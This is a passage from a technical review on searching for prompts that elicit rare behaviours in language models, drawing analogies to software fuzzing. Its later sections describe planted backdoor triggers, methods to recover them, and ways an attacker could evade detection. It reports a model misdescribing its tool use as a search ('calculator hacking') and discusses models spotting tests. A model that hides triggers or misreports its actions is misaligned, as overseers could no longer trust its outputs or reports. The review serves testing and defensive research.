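The estimate ranks B first, but running the model on all three shows that C is best. Practical methods start with more candidates, use the estimates to make a shortlist, and then run the model on each shortlisted candidate.

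For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,256, one backward pass gives the gradients at all 20 positions. Combining these gradients with the embedding table ranks about 2.6 million possible single-token changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the ranking takes about 10 billion multiplications, little more than running the model on one token. If the tester then tries only a shortlist of 500 changes, each step needs about 500 runs instead of 2.6 million.

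Angora's gradient descent on program conditions is similar, but it needs an extra run for every value. However, it can change a number by 1, while the smallest change to a prompt may move an embedding a long way.

That is the main reason the linear estimate fails. The estimated gain grows in proportion to the distance, but the estimate also becomes less reliable. Suppose the exact gain from moving a distance d is d − d²/4, so the linear estimate from the starting point is d. At a distance of 1, the estimate is 1 and the exact gain is 0.75. At 4, the estimate is 4 and the exact gain is zero. At 6, the estimate is 6 and the prompt gets worse by 3. Ranking by estimated gain therefore favors distant tokens, for which the estimate is worst.

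The space between embeddings may also be irregular, and the gradient describes a small step into that space. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) points out that a transformer is trained only on the vectors of real tokens, so it never learns to handle the points in between.

The tester also can't simply add the estimates for single changes, because two replacements that each help may cancel out when made together. If a behavior needs two words together, as in the models that Graham and colleagues trained to respond to "blooming flower", either word alone may produce no gain to estimate. Finally, the tester needs the model's weights and a score that varies smoothly. The method works for the log-probability of a fixed string, but a judge's verdict on a sampled response has no gradient, because sampling picks discrete tokens.

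HotFlip (2018) used gradient estimates to find single characters whose replacement would change a text classifier's answer. AutoPrompt (2020) used them to search for tokens that help a model fill in blanks, for example with a fact or the sentiment of a sentence. ARCA (2023) averages the estimate over several random tokens at the same position, so that it depends less on the slope at one point. It can also change the prompt and the response together, which lets a tester look for any pair that meets a condition instead of fixing the response in advance.

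### What short prompts can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used this kind of search to measure how far a prompt can steer a model. They borrowed the term "reachable set" from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to bring a system into a desired state. For a fixed text and a limit of k tokens, the reachable set contains every output the model can produce with greedy decoding when a prompt of at most k tokens is placed before the text.

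Their experiments targeted single output tokens, using three models (Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B) and short Wikipedia passages. For each target, they tried prompts of one, two and three tokens, then used gradient-guided replacement for prompts of four to ten. The token that actually came next in the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most likely next tokens were reachable at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, the search succeeded for only 46% of targets on Falcon 7B.

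A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, so these figures are lower bounds. Among the successful searches, the number of prompt tokens needed was surprisingly almost unrelated to the target's starting probability, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A very low starting probability is therefore poor evidence that a behavior takes a long prompt to reach, at least when the behavior is a single token.

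Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for one attention layer. The fixed text contributes a vector to the layer's output, and part of that vector may point away from the wanted output. The prompt has to cancel that part. If each prompt token can cancel at most an amount γ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the output when

size of the part to cancel > k · γ.

If the part has size 6 and γ is 1, five tokens can't be enough. Six might be, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The value of γ depends on the weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed embedding. Because the limit rises with k, the theorem rules out fewer outputs for longer prompts. A bound for one layer also doesn't carry over directly to a model with dozens of layers.

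The answer also depends on which outputs count. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model almost certain to produce it. That definition excludes gibberish, which Bhargava and colleagues deliberately allow. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates reachable sets by random sampling and concludes that control over generative models is fragile.

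### Arbitrary embeddings and real tokens

Gradient descent works better if the prompt doesn't have to consist of tokens. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors that the tester feeds to the model in place of token embeddings. The tester can adjust these vectors in small steps, and so can follow the gradient.

In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) compared soft prompts with prompts made of real tokens. They chose target probability distributions for the next token and searched for five-position prompts that made Llama 3.2 1B produce them. Soft prompts generally came closer to the targets than real tokens did, and mixed prompts improved as more of their positions were soft. But even soft prompts missed some targets. Distributions that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, or spread it almost evenly, were easier to match than those in between. Networks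 with random weights showed the same pattern, so training didn't cause it.

These results are mildly encouraging for string elicitation, because a tester who wants one particular token wants nearly all the probability on it, which is at the easy end of the range. But a user couldn't type a soft prompt, even one that works. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* reports that replacing each vector with the nearest token gives gibberish and loses the whole gain in performance. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to describe soft prompts in ordinary language, and the descriptions kept on average 32% of the original performance.

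*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses soft prompts for another purpose, to measure how much information a model needs before it shows a behavior. The measure is the number of free vectors required to elicit the behavior. If one vector is enough, the behavior is close by this measure, though there may be no short text that elicits it.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether you can elicit any behavior from a model. They prove that the transformer design most current models use is surjective when the inputs and outputs are vectors, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. This doesn't settle the question for prompts made of tokens, because the input that produces a given output may be a vector that doesn't correspond to any sequence of tokens.

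The core of the proof is short. Each part of such a transformer rescales its input to a limited size, computes something from it, and adds the result to the original input. Because the rescaled input has a limited size, so does the result. With single numbers instead of vectors, the output is

g(x) = x + b(x),

where b is continuous and always lies between −M and M. For any wanted output y, g(y − M) is at most y and g(y + M) is at least y. A continuous function can't get from one side of y to the other without passing through it, so some input gives exactly y. For vectors, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem takes the place of this last step. If every part is surjective, so is the whole stack.

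Jiang and Haghtalab also found such inputs for GPT-2. Their target outputs were 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which the model can't have seen, and 25 sequences of random words. Working from left to right, they adjusted one input vector by gradient descent for each token of the target. This worked for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token.

This is much weaker than making the model write those sentences. The experiment reads one output token from each input position, so the tester can freely choose a vector for every token of the answer. When a model generates text, the tester controls only the prompt, and the model builds the rest on its own earlier output. Jiang and Haghtalab show that surjectivity then fails after two steps, because the second output vector can differ from the first by only a limited amount. Their version of generation feeds the output vector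 back into the model, whereas a real model feeds back the embedding of the token it picked, so this theorem doesn't prove that any particular text is impossible to generate either. Jiang and Haghtalab also state that their positive results don't directly apply to prompts made of tokens.

Short prompts made of real tokens cannot produce most outputs. With greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one response. There are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens and 10¹⁵³ sequences of 30 tokens, so at most one sequence in 10⁵¹ can be the response to such a prompt. Nearly all 30-token sequences are nonsense, so this rules out few that a tester would care about. A tester can also include the wanted string in a longer prompt and ask the model to copy it.

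Yu and colleagues prove a related limit for prompts that must work on many questions at once. For some sets of questions, every transformer with fixed weights has some combination of answers that no prompt of limited length, placed before the questions, can produce. A prompt much shorter than the task usually has little effect, while a much longer one tends to make the model give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. A prompt of moderate length may therefore work better for a tester who wants it to cause a variety of false answers.

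### Recovering a prompt from activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies whether two inputs can share an output, whereas surjectivity is about whether every output has an input. The paper proves that, with probability one over a model's random starting weights, no two prompts produce the same activation vector at the last token, and that ordinary training doesn't change this. The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of choosing. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors.

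They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models they tested. Different prompts can still produce the same response, because many different vectors lead to the same choice of token.

Nikolaou and colleagues use the result to recover a prompt from its activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm, SIPIT, can find the tokens one at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded vector, then fixes that token and moves on to the second. For 20 tokens and the vocabulary of Llama 3, it needs at most about 2.6 million tries, although there are 10¹⁰² possible prompts. The compiler made the four-byte check easy in the same way, by splitting it into single bytes.

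Gradients make SIPIT faster by suggesting which tokens to try first. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, it tried roughly 270 tokens per position, about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and recovered every token of 50 prompts. On GPT-2, it recovered a 20-token prompt in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes. An older method that uses gradients to look for an approximate prompt took 102 minutes and recovered none of the prompts. Gradients alone were therefore not enough, and SIPIT succeeded because it also had exact feedback on each token.

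A tester who wants a new behavior doesn't have that feedback. SIPIT needs the activations at every position of a prompt that somebody has already run, and nobody has run the prompt the tester is looking for. Inventing target activations doesn't help, because almost no invented vector belongs to any real prompt. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly says that language models are invertible only if their inputs are restricted, and that an arbitrary input constructed to match a model's output needn't resemble the original.

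### Investigator models

The tester does have the wanted text, and can train a model to guess what prompt might have led to it. Li and colleagues' investigator models do this. Running the tested model forward, from a prompt to a response, is easy, and every run also provides an example of the reverse task. They train an investigator in four steps:

1. Collect pairs. Take ordinary prompts x from a dataset, run the tested model with greedy decoding, and record each response y. For their main experiment on fixed strings, they collected a million pairs from web text.
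2. Train the reverse mapping. Starting from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, they train the investigator to predict x from y. It learns to write prompts on the right subject, but these often don't make the wanted string very likely.
3. Refine by preference. For each of 25,000 new strings, the investigator writes five prompts. The tested model computes log p(y | x) for each, and further training makes the investigator favor the prompts that score higher.
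4. Penalize strategies already found. Repeat step 3 from the model produced by step 2, but subtract points for prompts that the earlier investigators would have written.

Step 3 uses a method called direct preference optimization. For a better prompt x⁺ and a worse one x⁻, training maximizes

log σ(β · [log p(x⁺ | y)/p₀(x⁺ | y) − log p(x⁻ | y)/p₀(x⁻ | y)]),

where p is the investigator, p₀ is the investigator before this round, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value rises when the investigator makes the better prompt more likely, relative to where it started, than the worse one. The setting β controls how strongly the investigator stays close to its starting point.

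On its own, this step often settles on one trick, such as asking the model to repeat the string. Step 4 is a form of an older optimization method called Frank–Wolfe, and it replaces the score with

log p(y | x) − λ · log p_prev(x | y),

where p_prev is the average of the earlier investigators. Suppose λ is 0.5. A request to repeat the string has a log-probability of −1 for the string, and the earlier investigators would write that request with a log-probability of −10, so its score is −1 + 5 = 4. A prompt in a new style makes the string less likely, at −4, but the earlier investigators would hardly ever write it, at −40. Its score is −4 + 20 = 16, so the new style wins. A separate term keeps the prompts close to natural text, since random gibberish would otherwise earn the largest bonus of all.

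For the string "most inexhaustible source of magic", the first round produced a request to repeat it. A later round produced the start of a J. K. Rowling quotation that continues with those words. The final investigator mixes the models from all rounds.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 4,096 strings that the model had written itself in response to passages of web text. The scores are log-probabilities, presumably averaged over tokens, so values closer to 0 are better:

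| Investigator | Average prompt | Best of several prompts | Variety (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse mapping only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| With one round of preference training | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

One round of preference training gives the best average but less than half as much variety as the reverse mapping. The combined model has a worse average but produces the best single prompts, because different strings need different strategies. A tester who can try 25 prompts and keep one should prefer the combined model.

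For rubrics, Li and colleagues work in two stages, proposing responses first and then finding prompts for them. They also tried training a single model directly on the judge's score, but this didn't help. In that test, the judge's typical probability for the wanted answer was about 32% after the reverse mapping alone, 32% after direct training and 50% with two stages, compared with 46% for the original prompts. A concrete response gives the search an intermediate goal, as Locus's added conditions did for fuzzers.

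They then tested two sets of rubrics on Llama 3.1 8B. One had 3,600 rubrics based on common misconceptions, such as the claim that matadors wave red capes because the color angers bulls. The other had 3,804 rubrics for unusual behaviors, based on descriptions in a manual of mental disorders. One of these asks for a response that suggests intrusive thoughts and repetitive attempts to suppress them. A search counted as successful if any of 25 prompts worked:

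| Investigator | False answers | Unusual behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse mapping only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| With one round of preference training | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds combined | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the 85% success rate came from the reverse mapping, which reached almost 82% alone. All the later training added 3.5 percentage points. Counting successes from any of the three rounds raised the rate to 93%, but that took 75 prompts instead of 25. The comparison also lacks plain sampling. Asking the model the original question 25 times might produce many of the misconceptions, since they are common in the text that models learn from.

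Some of the successes are also doubtful. For the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person horror story, and the model continued it with an invented enzyme in the vampire's saliva. The judge counted this as a false belief, though most readers would call it fiction. The same model served as both the judge and the model under test, so the two may share misconceptions.

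A gradient-guided search starts over for every target, while an investigator does most of its searching once, during training. In the experiment on fixed strings, the investigator's training used a million responses and about 500,000 scored prompts. That averages about 370 runs of the tested model for each of the 4,096 test strings, fewer than a gradient-guided search with a shortlist of 500 uses in a single step. This average excludes the compute used to train the investigator itself.

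An investigator can also start from a guess in the right area when no single token change gives a gain. It needs only the tested model's token probabilities, not its gradients, and its prompts are mostly readable. But Li and colleagues found that too many rounds of preference training on the same objective can make an investigator produce gibberish, and that penalizing old strategies brings little further gain after about four rounds.

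The reverse mapping also learns only from prompts that somebody thought to collect. If ordinary text about science never contains the phrase "lovely blooming flower", the investigator has no reason to guess that phrase from a wrong answer about science.

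## Where do language models differ from programs in ways that defeat the search?

A fuzzer can reach a line of code that no test has ever executed, because it uses the program's structure to guide its search. Language models lack much of this structure. Some of the gaps are inherent in how the models compute and write text, so no tool can fill them. Better judges and better ways of reading a model's weights could make up for others.

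### No branch graph

AFLGo can rank inputs because they take different routes through a program. Suppose a tester treats each of the 126 layers of the largest Llama 3 model as a basic block and the last layer as the target. Every prompt passes through all the layers in a single chain, with distances from 125 down to 0, so every prompt has the same mean distance, 62.5. AFLGo rescales distances by dividing by the gap between the largest and smallest in the pool, which is zero here. A finer graph, with a block for every multiplication, wouldn't help, because all prompts of the same length would still run every block.

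Pruning also fails within a forward pass. Beacon and SieveFuzz save time by stopping runs that have entered code with no route to the target. In a dense transformer, every layer leads to every possible next token, so the tester has no reason to stop partway through the layers. The tester can still stop between tokens. For example, if the response has to begin with a fixed string and the model uses greedy decoding, the first wrong token rules out a match, so the tester doesn't have to wait for the rest of a 500-token response.

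A score such as the log-probability of the target string can rank prompts, but it doesn't show which conditions a prompt still has to meet, whereas a control-flow graph does show this for a program's input. A dense transformer has no such branches to find, though better tools can improve the score.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Some transformers do skip part of the computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) records each choice as a layer, a token and an expert. The model in that study has 16 layers of 64 experts, so counting how often a prompt uses each expert gives a fingerprint of 1,024 numbers, which is the closest thing in a language model to AFL's record of branches.

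A fuzzer could keep every prompt that uses a new expert, but it would soon run out of new experts. Suppose the router in each layer picks eight of that layer's 64 experts for each token, evenly and at random. One prompt of 20 tokens then uses about 93% of the model's 1,024 experts, and two prompts use more than 99%. Real routers choose less evenly, so coverage would grow more slowly, but there are still only 1,024 experts to find.

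Whole paths have the opposite problem: there are so many that a fuzzer that kept every input with a new path would keep nearly every input. If we count only the top expert in each layer, a single token has 64¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, possible paths through the model. For a whole prompt, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives an upper bound that grows exponentially with both the number of layers and the length of the prompt. But *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, so a fuzzer might do better to reward only paths that are rare in ordinary text.

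Even then, routing would show only which experts a run has used. Any expert in one layer can follow any expert in the layer before, so all the experts in layer 10 are the same number of steps from the output. Distances are therefore as useless as in a dense transformer. An expert also makes a poor target, because it rarely has a single purpose. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes experts by the patterns that activate them. One expert may have several such patterns, and the same token can activate an expert in one context but not in another.

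### Thresholds for probabilistic behavior

An ordinary program either reaches a line on a given input or doesn't. Because random sampling can produce any response, a tester of language models has to choose a threshold τ and count a behavior as reached when

P(J(y) = 1) ≥ τ.

The right threshold depends on the tester's purpose. A developer who wants to study runaway output needs a prompt that produces it often, perhaps in half of all responses. For a company whose model answers a million similar requests a day, even a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten runaway responses a day.

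The tester can usually only estimate the rate, and a search makes many estimates. Suppose τ is 30%, and the tester generates ten responses to each prompt and accepts the prompts that show the behavior at least three times. A prompt with a true rate of 1% passes this test about once in 9,000 tries, so a search through 10,000 such prompts will report about one false success. The tester can catch it with little compute by generating 100 new responses to each accepted prompt. The opposite error is harder to fix. A prompt with a true rate of 30% fails the first test 38% of the time, and the search then discards it.

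Some testers set the threshold relative to the model's normal behavior. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that make a model write insecure code. They counted a phrase as working if it at least doubled the share of insecure programs. One phrase passed although it didn't resemble the one in the training data. Doubling is a weak requirement for a rare behavior, since a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would satisfy it.

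Greedy decoding gives a definite yes or no about whether a prompt triggers the behavior, but if users receive sampled responses, it doesn't show how often they will see it. Better tools may make that rate easier to estimate, but as long as models sample their responses, a tester will need to set a threshold for what rate counts as a find.

### Edits that change the whole computation

In a PNG file, one group of bytes gives the image's width and another holds the palette. A fuzzer that has found the right width can keep those bytes and work on the palette. Angora depends on this kind of separation when it tracks which bytes affect a condition.

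In a transformer, each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it. Changing the fifth token of a 20-token prompt can change the activations at 16 positions in every layer, and then every token of the response. Tracking each token's influence, as Angora does for bytes, would show only that the whole prompt affects the whole output.

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a contest to find triggers it had hidden in several language models. The contest also turned up odd effects that the firm had not planted. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard, describes wrapping a request for a haiku in the format of a tool call. The model answered in the format of a tool's response if the haiku was to be about spring, summer, rain or the ocean, but wrote an ordinary haiku if the subject was autumn, winter, Paris or leaves. Reordering the fields in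 the wrapper also often removed the effect. In another test, deleting the colon from a line that gave the current year changed the code that a model wrote.

Some file formats are just as sensitive as prompts. Changing one byte in a compressed file can garble everything after it, so a fuzzer can change the unpacked data and then compress the result. Similarly, a tester can search over descriptions of a prompt, such as its topic, tone and format, and let a language model write the text. Each change is then more meaningful, but the effects of the changes still depend on each other. In the haiku example, the topic determined whether the format had any effect.

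The tester can also measure which parts of a prompt matter by removing them. A 20-token prompt has 20 single tokens to remove and 190 pairs. If the target is a fixed string, scoring each shortened prompt takes one run of the model. If each prompt needs 30 sampled responses, the single removals take 600 responses and the pairs take 5,700. Language models therefore differ from software in degree here, and tools that predict the effect of an edit could reduce the difference.

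### False alarms when the behavior is rare

A crash is easy to recognize, but a judge that reads responses makes mistakes, and its false alarms can outnumber the real cases when a behavior is rare. Suppose the behavior appears in 1 of 10,000 responses, and the judge catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of the other responses. In a million responses, the judge flags the 100 real cases and 9,999 others, so about 99% of the flagged responses are false alarms.

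*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyzes the same problem for content that breaks a platform's rules. If the true rate is θ, the judge catches a share r of the real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the judge reports a rate of

rθ + f(1 − θ).

In the example this is 1.01%, or 101 times the true rate. If the judge missed half of the real cases, the figure would fall only to 1.005%. For a rare behavior, the tester should therefore work mainly on reducing f.

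The tester can also solve the formula for θ, but this requires a very accurate value of f. If a labeled sample put f at 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be negative. Somebody would have to label about a million responses to measure f with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which is as small as the true rate.

A corrected rate still doesn't show which of the flagged responses are real. For that, the tester needs a second check. The table assumes that each judge has the same error rates and that their errors are independent:

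| Check | Responses to read | Real cases left | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1,000,000 | 100 | 9,999 |
| Second judge | 10,099 | 100 | 100 |
| Third judge | 200 | 100 | 1 |

The second and third judges together add only about 1% to the cost of judging. At a minute per response, a person would need 168 hours to read everything the first judge flagged, but just over three hours to read what was left after the second.

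Different judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a specialized judging model with three language models. The specialized model was confidently wrong in 84 cases, and in 73 of them the language models' median verdict was the same wrong answer. If a second judge repeated the first one's errors that often, about 8,700 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain, and only about 1% of the responses left would be true positives. Confident errors may be unusually hard cases, so judges may agree less often on other mistakes.

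A mechanical check avoids much of this. A short program can detect a fixed string, a tool call or a response that reaches the token limit, and it makes almost no errors, so for these targets it gives the tester a signal nearly as good as a crash. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the bounds of their assignment, uses mechanical checks first and a judge only for the remaining cases.

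A successful search also makes the judge's errors less important. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a threshold τ on the true rate into a threshold on the judged rate:

f + (r − f)τ.

With the judge from the example, a threshold of 30% becomes 30.7%, so false alarms hardly matter at that rate. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1.01%, barely above the 1% that false alarms alone would produce. These figures assume that f stays at 1%, but a search that keeps high-scoring prompts tends to select those that trigger false alarms, which raises f.

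Software testers have the same trouble with bugs that produce a wrong result without a crash. Judge error is therefore mostly a practical problem that better judges and mechanical checks can reduce.

### Triggers without partial feedback

Suppose somebody has trained a model to write a certain sentence whenever the prompt contains three particular tokens. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, and at ten responses a second, trying them all would take about 3 million years. If the tester could confirm each token separately, the search would take at most 300,000 tries, or about eight hours.

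The four-byte check had the same two extremes, but a compiler could split that comparison into single bytes. Nobody knows how to rebuild a trained model to confirm a trigger one token at a time, so the tester depends on whatever partial feedback training happened to leave.

Researchers study this with planted triggers so that they know the right answer. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), for example, one set of three random words switches the model's output to French, and another makes the model write "MY NAME IS BOB".

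Planted triggers often give a search partial feedback, because part of the trigger can be enough to produce the behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the behavior about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B also responded often, especially to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less often. But they point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. The search would then lose this feedback.

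Activations may not help a tester who looks for the wrong sign. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The model combines the nine tokens in the first 10% to 20% of its layers, but simple classifiers that predict the language from its activations still output English in the middle and later layers. A tester who looked for French in those layers would see no progress, even with the complete trigger.

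### Recovering planted triggers

When single tokens of a trigger have some effect on their own, a search can build up the trigger from them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CSO-LLM* with models that classify text. They tested two sets of ten models, each with a three-token trigger, and recovered 25 of the 30 trigger tokens in one set and all 30 in the other. Four older gradient-based methods recovered between 0 and 8.

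The same group then applied the search to a form of runaway output. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write overlong summaries when the prompt contained "Tell me seriously". On legal texts, the summaries came out about seven times as long as the short ones the prompt asked for. The search works as follows:

1. Try every English token on its own and measure how much longer the summaries become.
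2. Keep the ten best tokens, extend each with every other token in every position, and keep the ten best results.
3. Repeat the second step until the score improves by less than 10%.

With about 41,000 English tokens, finding a three-token trigger this way means scoring about 2.1 million candidates instead of 6.9 × 10¹³. Scoring the 2.1 million would take six to nine hours on one graphics processor for the smallest model.

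Summary length alone is a poor score because words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" lengthen summaries even in a model without a trigger. The search therefore subtracts points if a candidate changes the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit request for a long summary. In one model, this moved "seriously" from 150th place to 7th, which put it on the list of ten. Across the models and datasets, the search recovered 24 to 30 of every 30 trigger tokens, compared with 7 to 19 when it used length alone. However, it also reported a trigger in up to three of every ten models that had none, and it works only if the tester already knows that the hidden behavior concerns length.

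A tester who doesn't know the behavior can look for traces of the training instead. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it started from, without running the suspect model at all. For each token, the method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token. It then checks how unusual this is, using several harmless retrainings of the same original model:

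z = (token's score − its mean in the harmless models) / its standard deviation there.

In one test, "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with wrong answers about capital cities, and the method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. The method found a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary cases, although only on models with fewer than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalizing a high score during training. In Khilar's test, this reduced recoveries from two of two to none, and the trigger worked as well as before.

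Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on models memorizing some of their training data. They give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, collect 510 outputs and look for recurring fragments. They then test which ones change the model's responses. The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to write a fixed sentence, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because the fragments already contain most of the trigger, the method needs little partial feedback.

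Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive style of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it, and that one would not have set off the behavior. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers of this kind from simple test models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research program, describes a similar limit. Methods that reconstruct triggers worked in more than half of the program's test rounds, but they assume that the trigger is small and always the same.

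A search can also elicit the behavior without finding the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a benchmark from models with known triggers and found that gradient-guided search never recovered the planted trigger, but found other text that produced the same behavior. That is enough for a tester who wants to know whether the model can show the behavior, but not for one who wants to know what somebody planted. A scan that also measured curvature, meaning how quickly the gradients change, recovered the planted trigger in 42% of cases.

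### Triggers that may be infeasible to find

No known method can find triggers quickly in every case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that deciding whether a network has a trigger is, in the worst case, harder than an NP-complete problem under standard assumptions. A trigger must work on every input in question, so even checking a proposed trigger can be hard. Replacing tokens with continuous values, as many gradient methods do, can also produce false triggers. In the paper's example, the value ½ makes a clean network appear to have a trigger, although no real trigger can contain that value. The proof that transformers are surjective has a similar gap, since the input it guarantees may not correspond to any text.

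*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) shows that cryptographic methods can make a trigger infeasible to find even with full access to the weights. Programs can also contain conditions that no fuzzer can feasibly meet, so this limit is not unique to language models.

Khilar points out that the cryptographic results assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. If a model instead learns its trigger from examples, the trigger arguably can't be that well hidden, because if training found the rule, someone with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

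Jane Street's contest suggests how hard the search is in practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that entrants had the complete weights of three 671-billion-parameter models and a smaller warm-up model. According to tushard, who cites the firm's summary, about 15 people found the warm-up model's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, though any mention of pi often worked too. Three people found the first large model's trigger, a starting board for the Game of Life drawn in letters and dots. Nobody fully identified the triggers of the other two.

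## What can be said about a behavior that the search has not found?

Unlike the entrants in Jane Street's contest, who knew that there were triggers to find, someone testing an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and can't tell from a failed search.

A search that finds a prompt eliciting a behavior proves that the behavior is possible, but perhaps no user will ever type that prompt. Jones and colleagues point out that searches find some cases too rare to matter in practice and miss others because they change the wrong part of the input or get stuck at a prompt they can't improve.

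If a search tries 10,000 prompts without finding a behavior, this doesn't show that the behavior is rarer than 1 in 10,000. The search bases new prompts on earlier ones, so all 10,000 may be variations on a few ideas.

A tester can learn more from a failed search by first running the same search on models with planted behaviors. Suppose the search finds 90% of the planted behaviors, and the tester initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model has the behavior. A failed search then lowers that chance to about 2.4%. This estimate assumes that natural behaviors are as easy to find as planted ones, and it doesn't measure how often users would see the behavior.

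### What plain sampling rules out

Random sampling does give a bound. If a share p of responses shows the behavior, the chance that n independent responses include no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a behavior does not appear in n responses, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. After 1,000 responses without the behavior, a tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million responses, or three and a half days at ten responses a second. Lowering it to 1 in a billion takes nine and a half years at the same speed. If the judge catches only half of the real cases, the bound doubles to 6/n.

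The bound applies only to the kind of prompts that the tester sampled. Suppose a phrase always causes the behavior but appears in only one in a billion requests. Three million ordinary requests will almost certainly not cause it, but anyone who knows the phrase can produce the behavior every time.

To estimate what users will see, the tester needs prompts like theirs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI gets them:

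1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep everything that came before each message.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Use automated judges to count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs.
4. After the release, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The simulation's median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. They could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same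 as for the previous model.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the test setup and the real product caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

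Sampling can also mislead if the model recognizes a test and behaves better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It correctly identified nearly all conversations from conventional tests.

Simulating deployment can't measure very rare behaviors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Outside testers don't have OpenAI's conversations, and public data gave less accurate estimates. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

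### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

A sample in which the behavior never appears can still contain useful information, because some prompts come closer to producing it than others. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. They convert each probability into a score,

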